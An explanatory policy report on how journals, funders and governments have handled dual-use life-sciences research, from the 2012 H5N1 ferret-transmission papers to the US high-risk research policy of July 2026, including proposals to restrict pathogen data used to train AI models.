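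In early 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, issued a joint statement. They wrote that some information was too useful to terrorists to publish, though they couldn't define it in advance. If an editor concluded that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits", the journal should change the paper or reject it. The editors also promised to publish research in enough detail for others to repeat it, as the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) recounts. These promises conflict when the details scientists need to repeat the research are the same ones someone would need to misuse it.

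The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published a longer report dated 2004, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It listed seven kinds of experiment that should go through a security review before anyone starts them:

1. Showing how to make a vaccine ineffective
2. Making a germ resistant to useful drugs
3. Making a germ more harmful, or a harmless one harmful
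4. Making a germ spread more easily
5. Changing which species a germ can infect
6. Helping a germ escape diagnosis or detection
7. Turning a germ or toxin into a weapon

The council's committee wanted reviews to start early because scientists discuss their results with colleagues and at conferences long before they submit a paper. The committee left decisions about publication to scientists and journals.

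The US government had little power over publication. Under a 1985 presidential directive, researchers may publish government-funded basic research freely unless the government classifies it. In 2005, the NSABB reviewed a paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus and approved it with suggested changes. Science published the paper without them, and its editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials could advise a journal but not order it to withhold a paper. The same year, a health official's objections delayed a paper that modelled a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply. The National Academy of Sciences, whose journal had accepted the paper, met with officials and then published it unchanged.

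In 2007, the NSABB wrote a guide for deciding such cases, excerpted in its *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*. Research meets the guide's test for concern only if a reviewer can reasonably anticipate direct misuse, and the board had in mind threats to whole populations. Reviewers also consider whether the information is new, how much skill misuse would require, how soon it could happen and whether countermeasures exist. They then weigh the risks against the benefits and choose among several options.

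| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Content | Publish as written, add context about benefits and safety, or remove sensitive details |
| Timing | Publish now, or wait until an agreed condition is met |
| Distribution | Give it to everyone, only to selected people who need it, or to no one |

The board said that restrictions should be rare and admitted that any such assessment is subjective. It also noted that most scientific journals don't consider limiting who can read a paper. The guide therefore included an option that most journals had no way to carry out, and the board chose that option four years later.

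### Two papers on H5N1

By 2011, H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. The people who died had caught it from birds, and scientists didn't know whether the virus could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. Two teams tested this in ferrets, the usual animal model for how flu spreads among humans. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. Each team produced an altered virus that could pass between ferrets through the air.

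Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to Science. Kawaoka submitted his to Nature. The NSABB reviewed both papers that autumn and thought their main finding was important because it showed that H5N1 might one day cause a pandemic, but it feared the details would let others make such a virus. In December it unanimously recommended publishing the papers without those details, and asked for a way to share the details with researchers who had a legitimate need. *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns, Casadevall and colleagues, 2012) explained the board's view that full publication would do more harm than good.

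In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which lasted about a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a two-day meeting on the papers in February. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, the group agreed on all the major points except full publication, which the NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, and the NIH official Anthony Fauci did not support. (CIDRAP is a University of Minnesota research centre that runs an infectious disease news service.) Participants said that no practical system existed for giving the details only to people who needed them. Such a system would have to reach scientists and officials in many countries while keeping the details secret. Participants also thought experts could work out the omitted details, because the teams had used known methods.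 Critics complained that the organisers had invited so many flu researchers that the outcome was never in doubt.

Both teams revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

### Why the board changed its mind

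The revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that Fouchier's virus had not killed any ferrets that caught it through the air. It killed ferrets only when researchers put very high doses directly into their windpipes, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). The majority in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) concluded that the mutations in the papers did not appear to make H5N1 both highly harmful and able to spread through the air, and therefore thought that nobody could use the papers to cause harm in the near term.

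The majority also expected more benefit than before. They had seen unpublished data on how the virus was changing in nature, which suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. They acknowledged that these uses needed more research. They worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful health information and become less willing to cooperate. Countries such as Indonesia had already complained that they gained too little from sharing flu samples.

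It is less clear how much the lack of a system for sharing the details affected the vote. In a short public statement, the NSABB (2012) said additional information had changed its assessment. It cited the lower risk of immediate misuse, the expected health benefits and the need for global cooperation, which depends on free sharing of information. It did not say the lack of a sharing system had played a part. In its longer findings, the board urged the government to build such a system quickly, but mainly for future papers.

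But the board's December advice depended on a system for giving the details to health officials while keeping them from wrongdoers. Without one, removing the details from the papers meant keeping them from the officials too. A member who still thought the papers were somewhat dangerous could therefore have had a good reason to vote for publication.

NIH's director, Francis Collins, also told the board that, according to government lawyers, it had no authority to redact papers. The National Academies list the government's inability to require redaction among the circumstances of the March vote, but the board did not give it as a reason in either document.

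The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would help someone cause harm in the near term. They disagreed with the majority about what the ferret experiments implied for people. In their reading, his viruses could spread through the air and appeared as harmful as the original strain, which was often fatal in humans. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

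The dissenters also doubted that the benefits would come soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, so looking for the published mutations could distract health officials from more important ones. Existing surveillance also could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. This was a strong objection to the majority's case, which relied partly on better surveillance. But the dissenters agreed that the world needed a way to share sensitive results.

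One of them, Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, complained in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to bring about a reversal. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) quotes his view that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". Fouchier had told the board about a further result not in his paper. The majority itself had said the paper should leave out any extra information that would help someone make a virus both highly harmful and airborne.

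In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced on 19 April that he and the health secretary had accepted the board's advice and had informed the journals of their decision. He noted that the Dutch government was conducting its own review. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May.

### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law that let them censor research. They turned to a European Union regulation on exporting technology with civilian and military uses, and told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, publishing without one could have brought him up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He at first refused to apply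 for a licence, but later applied and received it. *Science* published the paper in June 2012.

The regulation exempts basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. At other times, he said the work would help prevent or treat bird flu, which made it sound more like applied research. In *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Charatsis finds the scope of this exemption contentious in both Europe and the United States.

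Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court ruled for the government in 2013. In 2015, an appeals court annulled that ruling because the centre had received its licence and so had no case to bring. The appeals court did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government was entitled to require a licence.

Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop a Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, described some of the remaining problems in an interview with The Trench. A paper in a Dutch journal would not formally be an export, he said, yet people around the world could read it within minutes. He also thought it would be rather absurd to need a licence for a conference talk or an email, and Fouchier had already announced his first results in Malta.

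US export rules have a similar weakness, because they generally exempt published information. They also hinder selective sharing. If authors leave a method out of a paper, the method is not public, and they may need a licence to give it to a foreign scientist. Bird flu was spreading outside the United States, so many of the people with the best reason to see the details would have been foreigners.

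### Review at the end of a project

Four or five years before the Malta conference, Fouchier had applied for NIH money to find out whether H5N1 could become airborne, and NIH had funded the project. His laboratory had raised its safety level for the work, and nobody accused him of breaking any rules. He had also served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct. Van der Bruggen says people had not previously seen much difference between securing a virus and securing information about it.

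Early in a project, a reviewer can ask for a safer strain or a different experiment. By December 2011, the virus existed and the NSABB could advise only on what to publish, when, and for whom. Some of the information had already spread through Fouchier's talk and the drafts that reviewers had read. Removing details could still have hindered someone who lacked the skill to work them out, but would have done less to stop an expert.

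The board's advice had an effect, even though nobody had to follow it. Neither journal published until about five months after the December recommendation, and both teams rewrote their papers. But this depended on the journals' cooperation. In 2012, Nature's editors decided as a general policy not to remove key findings or send them only to selected readers, so Nature would probably not have followed the same advice again.

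The American government was involved in Fouchier's Dutch project because it had funded the work through NIH. If a private Dutch donor had paid instead, NIH would have had no grant through which to supervise the work. The Dutch government had legal power over Fouchier, but its export rules were meant for goods and technology leaving the country and were a poor fit for a scientific paper.

In response, the United States adopted rules from 2012 on that moved more of the review to the funding stage. In April 2012, it also removed the review of specific experiments from the NSABB's charter. The board had reviewed only six manuscripts since 2005.

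### How often journals refuse papers

Most journals and funders that have reported figures flagged very few papers or proposals, and none reported rejecting one for security reasons. The figures below come from Rappert and the National Academies.

| Who did the screening | Number screened | Flagged for closer review | Rejected on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | Sample of 16,000 | 3 | Not given |
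| Nature Publishing Group, biology papers, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| Nature, 2015–2016 | Not given | 6 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, grant applications, 2009–early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 |

The Nature group flagged about one paper in 2,600. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, flagged two applications and turned both down because of their scientific quality, not for the reason it flagged them. The microbiology society told the National Academies in 2017 that it rejected no manuscripts solely because they were dual-use research of concern.

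Surveys show that many journals rarely checked papers for security risks. Researchers wrote to 400 life-sciences journals for a survey published in 2011. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use research and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. In a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, about three-quarters thought editors should consider security risks, but only 11 had any experience of a security review. None had ever refused a paper on those grounds. With so few reviews, the lack of refusals is weak evidence of what editors would do with a paper they believed was dangerous.

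The low numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that reviewers miss them. Rappert finds the low numbers remarkable because the US government put billions of dollars into biodefence after 2001, much of it for the kind of work most likely to raise concern. Reviewers were supposed to weigh future benefits and harms, but the policies did not explain how. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who served on the NSABB, told the National Academies that editors and peer reviewers lack the training to recognise dangerous research. Some authors may also leave out sensitive details before submitting a paper, which these figures would not show.

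When journals alter a paper, they often add material. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* describes editors who almost always chose full publication, usually asked for more detail on safety and security, and often ran an editorial about the value of the work. Restricting publication was often impractical, because work done in an open laboratory is hard to classify afterwards and US policy offered almost nothing between classification and full publication. The 2012 policy allowed agencies to ask for voluntary redactions, but by June 2017 none had reported using one.

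A few papers have been published with details left out. In 2013, researchers in California reported a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism but withheld its genetic information because they knew of no antidote to its toxin. After an editor consulted outside experts and federal law enforcement, the journal Science also limited what it published about gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

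Openness can also correct mistaken fears. Some scientists have suggested that later technical information made the mousepox and milk papers seem less useful to an attacker than they first had. They argue that this information would not have emerged if only a small group had been able to read the papers.

### Sharing data only with vetted researchers

The sharing system the NSABB wanted in 2012 would have been a form of managed access. Nature's editor, Philip Campbell, later asked who would hold the information, who would decide which people could see it, and how it could stay confidential once it reached a university. Recent proposals answer these questions better for large datasets than for papers.

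*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for new data that could help AI models design more dangerous viruses. Most biological data would remain unrestricted.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
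| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must also prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Users need approval for a particular use |
| 4 | Changes that make possible human pandemic viruses worse than natural strains | Advance screening and the strictest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to run on a secure computer that holds the data, and staff or software would check the results before releasing them. Researchers in England already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained on it would also stay in the environment, since someone could otherwise take away a model that had learned from the data.

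Bloomfield and colleagues think data may be easier to control than computing power or code, because biological data are expensive to produce and require expertise. Excluding viral data from training made two biological AI models worse at tasks involving viruses. But the protein-model experiment by Maiwald and colleagues showed that anyone who already has the missing sequences can undo such filtering with few resources, so it matters a great deal who has access to the data.

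Bloomfield and colleagues also try to fix faults in earlier oversight. They criticise rules based on what scientists can "reasonably" anticipate, the standard the NSABB used in 2007, and want clear categories of data instead. An independent Pathogen Data Board would set the rules for all scientists, including those without government funding. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would not apply to data on a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

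The proposed levels are preliminary. The scheme assumes that a model needs detailed data about a trait, such as how easily a virus spreads, to predict that trait well. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce, and if that approach works widely, the levels would need revision. The scheme also doesn't restrict data that is already public, requires expensive secure computers, and would work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopted similar rules.

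A trusted research environment would not have solved the H5N1 problem. It can stop someone from copying millions of records, but anyone who has read a short list of mutations can remember it or write it down.

Participants in a 2025 workshop on computational biology disagreed about how much restrictions can achieve. In the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Valda Vinson of *Science* said journals still handle security cases individually and lack "a good general solution". Lynda Stuart, a specialist in AI and biology, said developers could release a model without some of its data. But the model would then be less useful for designing treatments, and a determined attacker could retrain it on other data.

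Steinn Sigurðsson of the preprint server arXiv, which receives about 20,000 papers a month, said that copies of a paper spread as soon as it is online. Removing it can draw attention to it, so leaving it up is sometimes safer. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, gave an example. His team had used its AI model to design molecules similar to the nerve agent VX, and a journal accidentally left their article about the work online for a month despite efforts to censor it. People later contacted him wanting to use the technology to design chemical weapons, and he refused.

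Sigurðsson argued that restrictions usually delay the spread of information without preventing it. Imperiale and the microbiologist David Relman had already told the National Academies, for the 2017 review, that delay can be worthwhile. They proposed giving risky results first to people who could reduce the danger, for example by developing a treatment, and to everyone else once the danger had fallen. The botulism case was similar, although the researchers later learned that existing antitoxins worked against the new strain.

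Delay also has a downside. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave H5N1 as an example. By 2025, the virus was spreading among cows as well as birds, and she said scientists knew less about it than they should, partly because research on it had been so hard to do.

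## US funding rules for dangerous pathogen research, 2012 to 2026

The US government has little power to stop a journal from publishing a paper, but it can refuse to fund the experiment. It relied more on its control of funding after the dispute over the H5N1 papers. Between 2012 and 2026 it issued five main policies on dangerous pathogen research and twice suspended funding for some of it.

| Date | Measure | Research it covered | Effect |
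|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | DURC policy for federal agencies | Seven effects in 15 listed germs and toxins | Agencies look for risky projects among those they fund |
| 2014 | DURC policy for institutions | The same list | Universities and other institutions set up review committees |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread | Funding stops while the government weighs risks and benefits |
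| 2017 | Guidance on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Work likely to create, transfer or use such pathogens | Departments review proposals before funding them |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Both DURC and enhanced pandemic pathogens | One framework replaces the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | Funding stops until a new policy is ready |
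| July 2026 | Policy on high-risk research | Seven outcomes in any biological agent, and some foreign research | Agencies may not fund it |

### Reviews before the results exist

*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the earlier policies worked. Under the 2012 policy, a project counted as dual use research of concern (DURC) if it met three conditions: it used one of the 15 listed agents, it was likely to produce one of the seven listed effects, such as making a germ spread more easily, and someone could directly misuse the results to do serious harm. The researchers then needed a plan to reduce the risk, which could include changing the experiment, adding security, or testing whether existing drugs and vaccines still worked.

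Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two more documents in February 2013, a month after flu scientists ended their own pause. The documents set out new policies for research on certain pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. The 2014 policy required institutions to review such work themselves.

In the autumn of 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or transmissible. These experiments were a kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and much of which is low-risk. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised on which experiments deserved more oversight, and in 2016 it proposed the name "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small part that could create a pathogen both highly transmissible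 and highly virulent.

The 2017 guidance called for reviewing such work before funding it. At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, a separate group judged each proposal by eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether the researchers could respond to an accident. Unlike the NSABB in 2011, this group reviewed projects early enough for them to be changed.

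According to GAO, NIH had referred only four projects to the review group by July 2025. Researchers changed three of them or dropped some of the work to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the group recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but it found no feasible, safer way to answer the same scientific questions.

By comparison, from December 2017 to June 2024 NIH supported about 200 to 300 projects a year that used agents on the DURC list. These yearly figures overlap because many projects last several years. They also include every project that used a listed agent, whether or not it involved a dangerous experiment. HHS told the White House how many projects qualified as DURC but did not make the number public. GAO gives no count of the projects that lost funding in the 2014 pause or the 2025 suspension.

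The small number of referrals could mean that few scientists wanted to do such work, or that the definition was too narrow. Some researchers may have avoided the review. At NIH's infectious disease institute, a committee told applicants whether a proposal needed department-level review, and applicants could then remove the relevant work or submit a new proposal. Those changes could make research safer without appearing in the referral count. Still, the department-level review altered or stopped all four projects it considered, while journals that screened tens of thousands of papers reported no rejections on security grounds.

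### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that, according to NIH, combined and replaced the 2012 and 2014 DURC policies and the 2017 guidance. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that it also gave more attention to extinct pathogens, which scientists could recreate from their genomes, and to threats to plants and animals.

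Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. In an article that July, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch and his co-authors called the existing restrictions insufficient. They thought the new policy would set firm rules on whether and under what conditions scientists could do this work.

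Agencies had until May 2025 to prepare their own guidance. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Three days later, a memo to NIH's own scientists, *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research* (Schor, 2025), explained that the order superseded NIH's implementation of the policy. Agencies had spent a year preparing to use the 2024 policy, but there was almost no time to see whether it worked.

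The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) explained to researchers in June how the agency would carry this out. NIH suspended affected projects until the new policy was in place. It ended funding for projects in foreign countries that the government considered a concern or believed had inadequate oversight.

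### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July 2026, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced it to researchers on 28 July. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes, if it could also do serious harm to society:

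1. Making a biological agent more harmful
2. Disrupting immunity to it, or making a vaccine less effective
3. Making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. Changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

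Most of these resemble the experiments the National Research Council listed in its 2004 report. The council wanted someone to review such experiments first, whereas the 2026 policy denies them federal money.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of the research, so a pathogen no longer has to be listed for the policy to apply. A list is easy to apply, but it misses dangerous results from pathogens that nobody thought to include. The mousepox experiment of 2001 used a virus that doesn't infect people, so a list of human diseases would have missed it. Lists also go out of date. Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that policy seldom moves as quickly as science, so oversight needs to be flexible.

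The disadvantage is that the policy is vague. Its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things. A scientist who studies how a mould becomes resistant to a farm fungicide could produce the third outcome. Whether the ban applies would depend on how much harm the result could do. The policy gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions or large losses in farm trade, but sets no threshold.

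The harm can also include an information hazard, so the ban could apply to a project because of what other people would learn from its results.

Agencies may still fund a middle category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, after an outside review. It covers experiments that experts would expect to lead to one of the seven outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood". For example, an experiment with a 0.1% chance of producing a more transmissible virus, in experts' judgment, would probably need no special review. One with a 5% chance would need a review, and one with a 60% chance would probably be ineligible for funding. The policy gives no percentages, so reviewers have to decide where between 5% and 60% a risk becomes "substantial".

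Fouchier's H5N1 project, which tested whether the virus could become airborne, falls under the fourth outcome and shows how much the rules have tightened. Under the 2017 guidance, his proposal would probably have gone to the department-level group, which could have approved it with changes. Under the 2026 policy, NIH would almost certainly have to reject it. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, so he could argue for an exception, but he would have to show that the benefit was real.

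### From attestation to audit

A proposal that might involve this kind of research goes through six steps:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it may, the researcher and the institution's review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. An official at the institution certifies the application.
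3. The funding agency checks the attestation and looks for risks that the researcher and institution missed. If it is considering the project for funding, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
4. A single independent review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
5. The agency makes the decision. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan.
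6. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher stops immediately and notifies the agency within 24 hours.

Federal agencies set up the review body, and its members include government officials as well as outside experts, so it is more independent of the researchers than of the government. Agency heads can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, for a public health or agricultural emergency or for work critical to national security.

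"Risk mitigation" now also has a narrower meaning. Under the earlier policies, a plan could explain how to do a dangerous experiment safely, for example with better containment. The 2026 plan must explain how the researchers will avoid doing dangerous gain-of-function research.

The procedure depends heavily on the first step, because a project that the researcher declares harmless may never reach the review body. To discourage false declarations, the body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. At that rate, someone who filed one false attestation a year for four years would have a 68% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75⁴). At 5%, the chance would be about 19%. The policy sets no minimum rate, and an audit might not uncover a false attestation.

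Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Each grant must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain federal money by deception. Because one scientist's violation can count against a whole university, universities have a strong reason to check what their scientists sign, and a reason to discourage research that is probably harmless but hard to classify.

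The policy leaves publication decisions mostly to journals and gives the government no new power to block a paper. It suggests that editors consider stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work, and a mitigation plan can include warning a journal before submitting a paper.

### Research outside the rules

The policy exempts most purely computational research. A scientist may use a computer model to design a more transmissible virus, or build software to do so, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

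The policy's gap for computational work is deliberate. Much computational biology is useful and harmless, and a design on a computer can't infect anyone. But a published design can be an information hazard, and the policy counts that as a possible harm when the same result comes from a laboratory experiment.

Privately funded research is a second gap, because the ban applies only to federal funding. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funds must still evaluate all their life-sciences research, whoever funds it, and report any potentially dangerous work to their main federal funder each year. Companies and institutes with no federal life-sciences funds are only encouraged to provide equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal funds. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require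 new legislation. GAO describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would ban federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work, and two bills from March 2025 that would create an independent board to approve federal funding. GAO's descriptions of these bills don't include a general ban on privately funded work.

The rules are stricter abroad in one respect, because US agencies may not fund any life-sciences research in a country of concern, even if the experiment is harmless. In other foreign countries, before funding research that could pose a threat, they must assess the risk and the institution's ability to oversee it. The policy does not apply to foreign laboratories that take no US money.

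A separate draft from NIH (2026) would extend its biosafety guidelines from genetic engineering to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Comments were due by 19 October. The draft mainly concerns laboratory safety, so it would do little about the misuse of published results.

### The November deadline

The policy set a series of deadlines, counted from 20 July:

| Deadline | What was due |
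|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | The independent review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Guidance for research institutions, and the list of countries, institutions and people of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Review committees at institutions, new terms in grants and contracts, and each agency's full implementation guidance |

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) said the policy would take effect in mid-November. It is unclear whether agencies met that deadline. There was no known guidance for institutions by early December, though an agency may have issued some with little publicity.

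The policy keeps the 2025 suspension in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. In early September, NIH still said on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that all research flagged as potentially dangerous would remain on hold until it set its own requirements. Delay matters most to scientists whose work has already stopped, including those whose projects the new review body might approve.

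### What the research has produced

GAO's report offers evidence on whether gain-of-function research of concern is worth its risks. GAO reviewed 11 publications and seven biosecurity reports and interviewed eight experts. The report predates the 2026 policy, so it can't show how well that policy works.

| Question | Experts' answers |
|---|---|
| Has the research advanced knowledge of pathogens? | Seven said yes, though one of them called the advances incremental |
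| Has it helped produce vaccines and treatments? | Four said yes and four disagreed |
| Does it pose safety and security risks? | Seven said yes, and one thought people overstated the risks |

GAO chose four of the experts because they had written articles in its review, and the other four so that two emphasised the benefits of the research and two emphasised the risks. Selecting for a range of views made disagreement likely, so the panel's even split on vaccines and treatments does not measure scientific opinion.

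Supporters of the research count its indirect contributions. One expert said it had helped scientists produce the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell cultures, so that they could test whether a vaccine worked. Sceptics want a direct link between an experiment and a product. One argued that companies develop vaccines against diseases found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never appear there. A 2023 article in GAO's review said that earlier experiments on bird flu and bat coronaviruses had not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug.

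Both sides could therefore accept the same history and still disagree. Basic research seldom leads straight to a product, so the sceptics' test would make most biology look useless. But it's reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of benefit from research that might start a pandemic. The 2026 policy directs reviewers to weigh contributions to vaccines and treatments but doesn't specify which standard to use.

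The evidence of harm is also limited. No publication that GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. One of the eight experts thought it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but other explanations were also plausible. A few decades without a confirmed case are only weak evidence against a small annual risk, which matters because a single accident could be catastrophic.

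### Secrecy

GAO found that HHS agencies had suitable written procedures for assessing dangerous research. It did not examine whether the agencies followed them, and outsiders can't easily check, because HHS publishes little about the results of these assessments.

HHS publishes its review criteria and short descriptions of the four projects that went to department-level review. It has not regularly published how many higher-risk projects it supports, what its DURC reviews concluded or what researchers did to reduce the risks. Agencies already compile much of this information for the White House. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they didn't publish it because nobody required them to. Officials at two other HHS agencies supported releasing general figures, though some warned that details could reveal private information or create security risks.

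That concern is reasonable for descriptions of experiments but much weaker for totals. Knowing that NIH had approved, say, 12 risky projects and rejected three (these figures are invented) would not help anyone make a weapon, but it would help the public judge whether reviewers ever reject a project.

GAO recommended that HHS publish this information and update it regularly. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, as in 2023, when GAO asked it to standardise its terms and say more about who reviews proposals and how they apply the criteria. HHS had not carried out the 2023 recommendations by December 2025.

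Disclosure requirements have improved somewhat. Since June 2025, NIH has required many of the institutions it funds to post their biosafety committees' minutes online. Under the 2026 policy, the new review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations and provide its members' names. The agencies will send the White House their own annual reports, which will also cover privately funded work that institutions disclose.

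### Critics and supporters

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in the Wall Street Journal. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he based it on three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedicine must watch for risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for how they report those risks.

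Lipsitch shares the first concern. He has long argued that gain-of-function research could cause a pandemic, and he cautiously supported the 2025 order when Trump signed it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts told the journal Science that the order's wording was vague and could stop low-risk studies with large potential benefits.

The 2026 policy drew the same complaint. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but argued that the policy defines several categories so broadly that stopping research in them would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today also feared that limits on carefully regulated research would weaken preparedness.

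Earlier experience gives this complaint some support. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that before COVID-19, changing policies had already delayed or discouraged lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses. Scientists described the review system of the time as slow, opaque and restrictive. Gronvall raised the same problem in 2025, complaining that obstacles to H5N1 research had left scientists knowing too little about the virus.

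These are mostly reports from scientists who want to do the research, and nobody has counted the useful studies that never took place or the accidents or attacks that the rules prevented. The critics and Lipsitch may also disagree less than they seem to, since a person can want a ban on the most dangerous experiments and still think this policy describes them too loosely. Clear guidance with worked examples could settle much of the argument over that description.

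### The NSABB's present state

The NSABB has no role in the new procedure, and the 2026 policy doesn't mention it.

In early September 2026, NIH's page for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity listed five voting members, including the chair, out of a possible 25. Eighteen members had voted on Fouchier's revised paper in 2012. The last meeting the page listed was on 21 November 2024. The board's charter, filed on 7 April 2024, was to expire after two years unless renewed. The page still showed that charter five months after the two years ended, so it is unclear whether the board can currently operate. Federal law requires the board to exist, so it is more likely to stay inactive than to be formally abolished.

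The board did not finish its task of recommending safeguards for computer models and datasets that could help someone design a pathogen, an area that the 2026 policy mostly exempts. It was to consider identity checks on users and tests of how well, and how readily, a model assists with dangerous biology.

The charge relies on the definitions in the 2024 policy, which no longer applies. The new group of agencies will monitor some of the same developments, but its duties under the policy don't include recommending safeguards or publishing its findings. NSABB meetings, by contrast, are open to the public unless the health secretary closes them.

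## How AI researchers have reviewed their own publications

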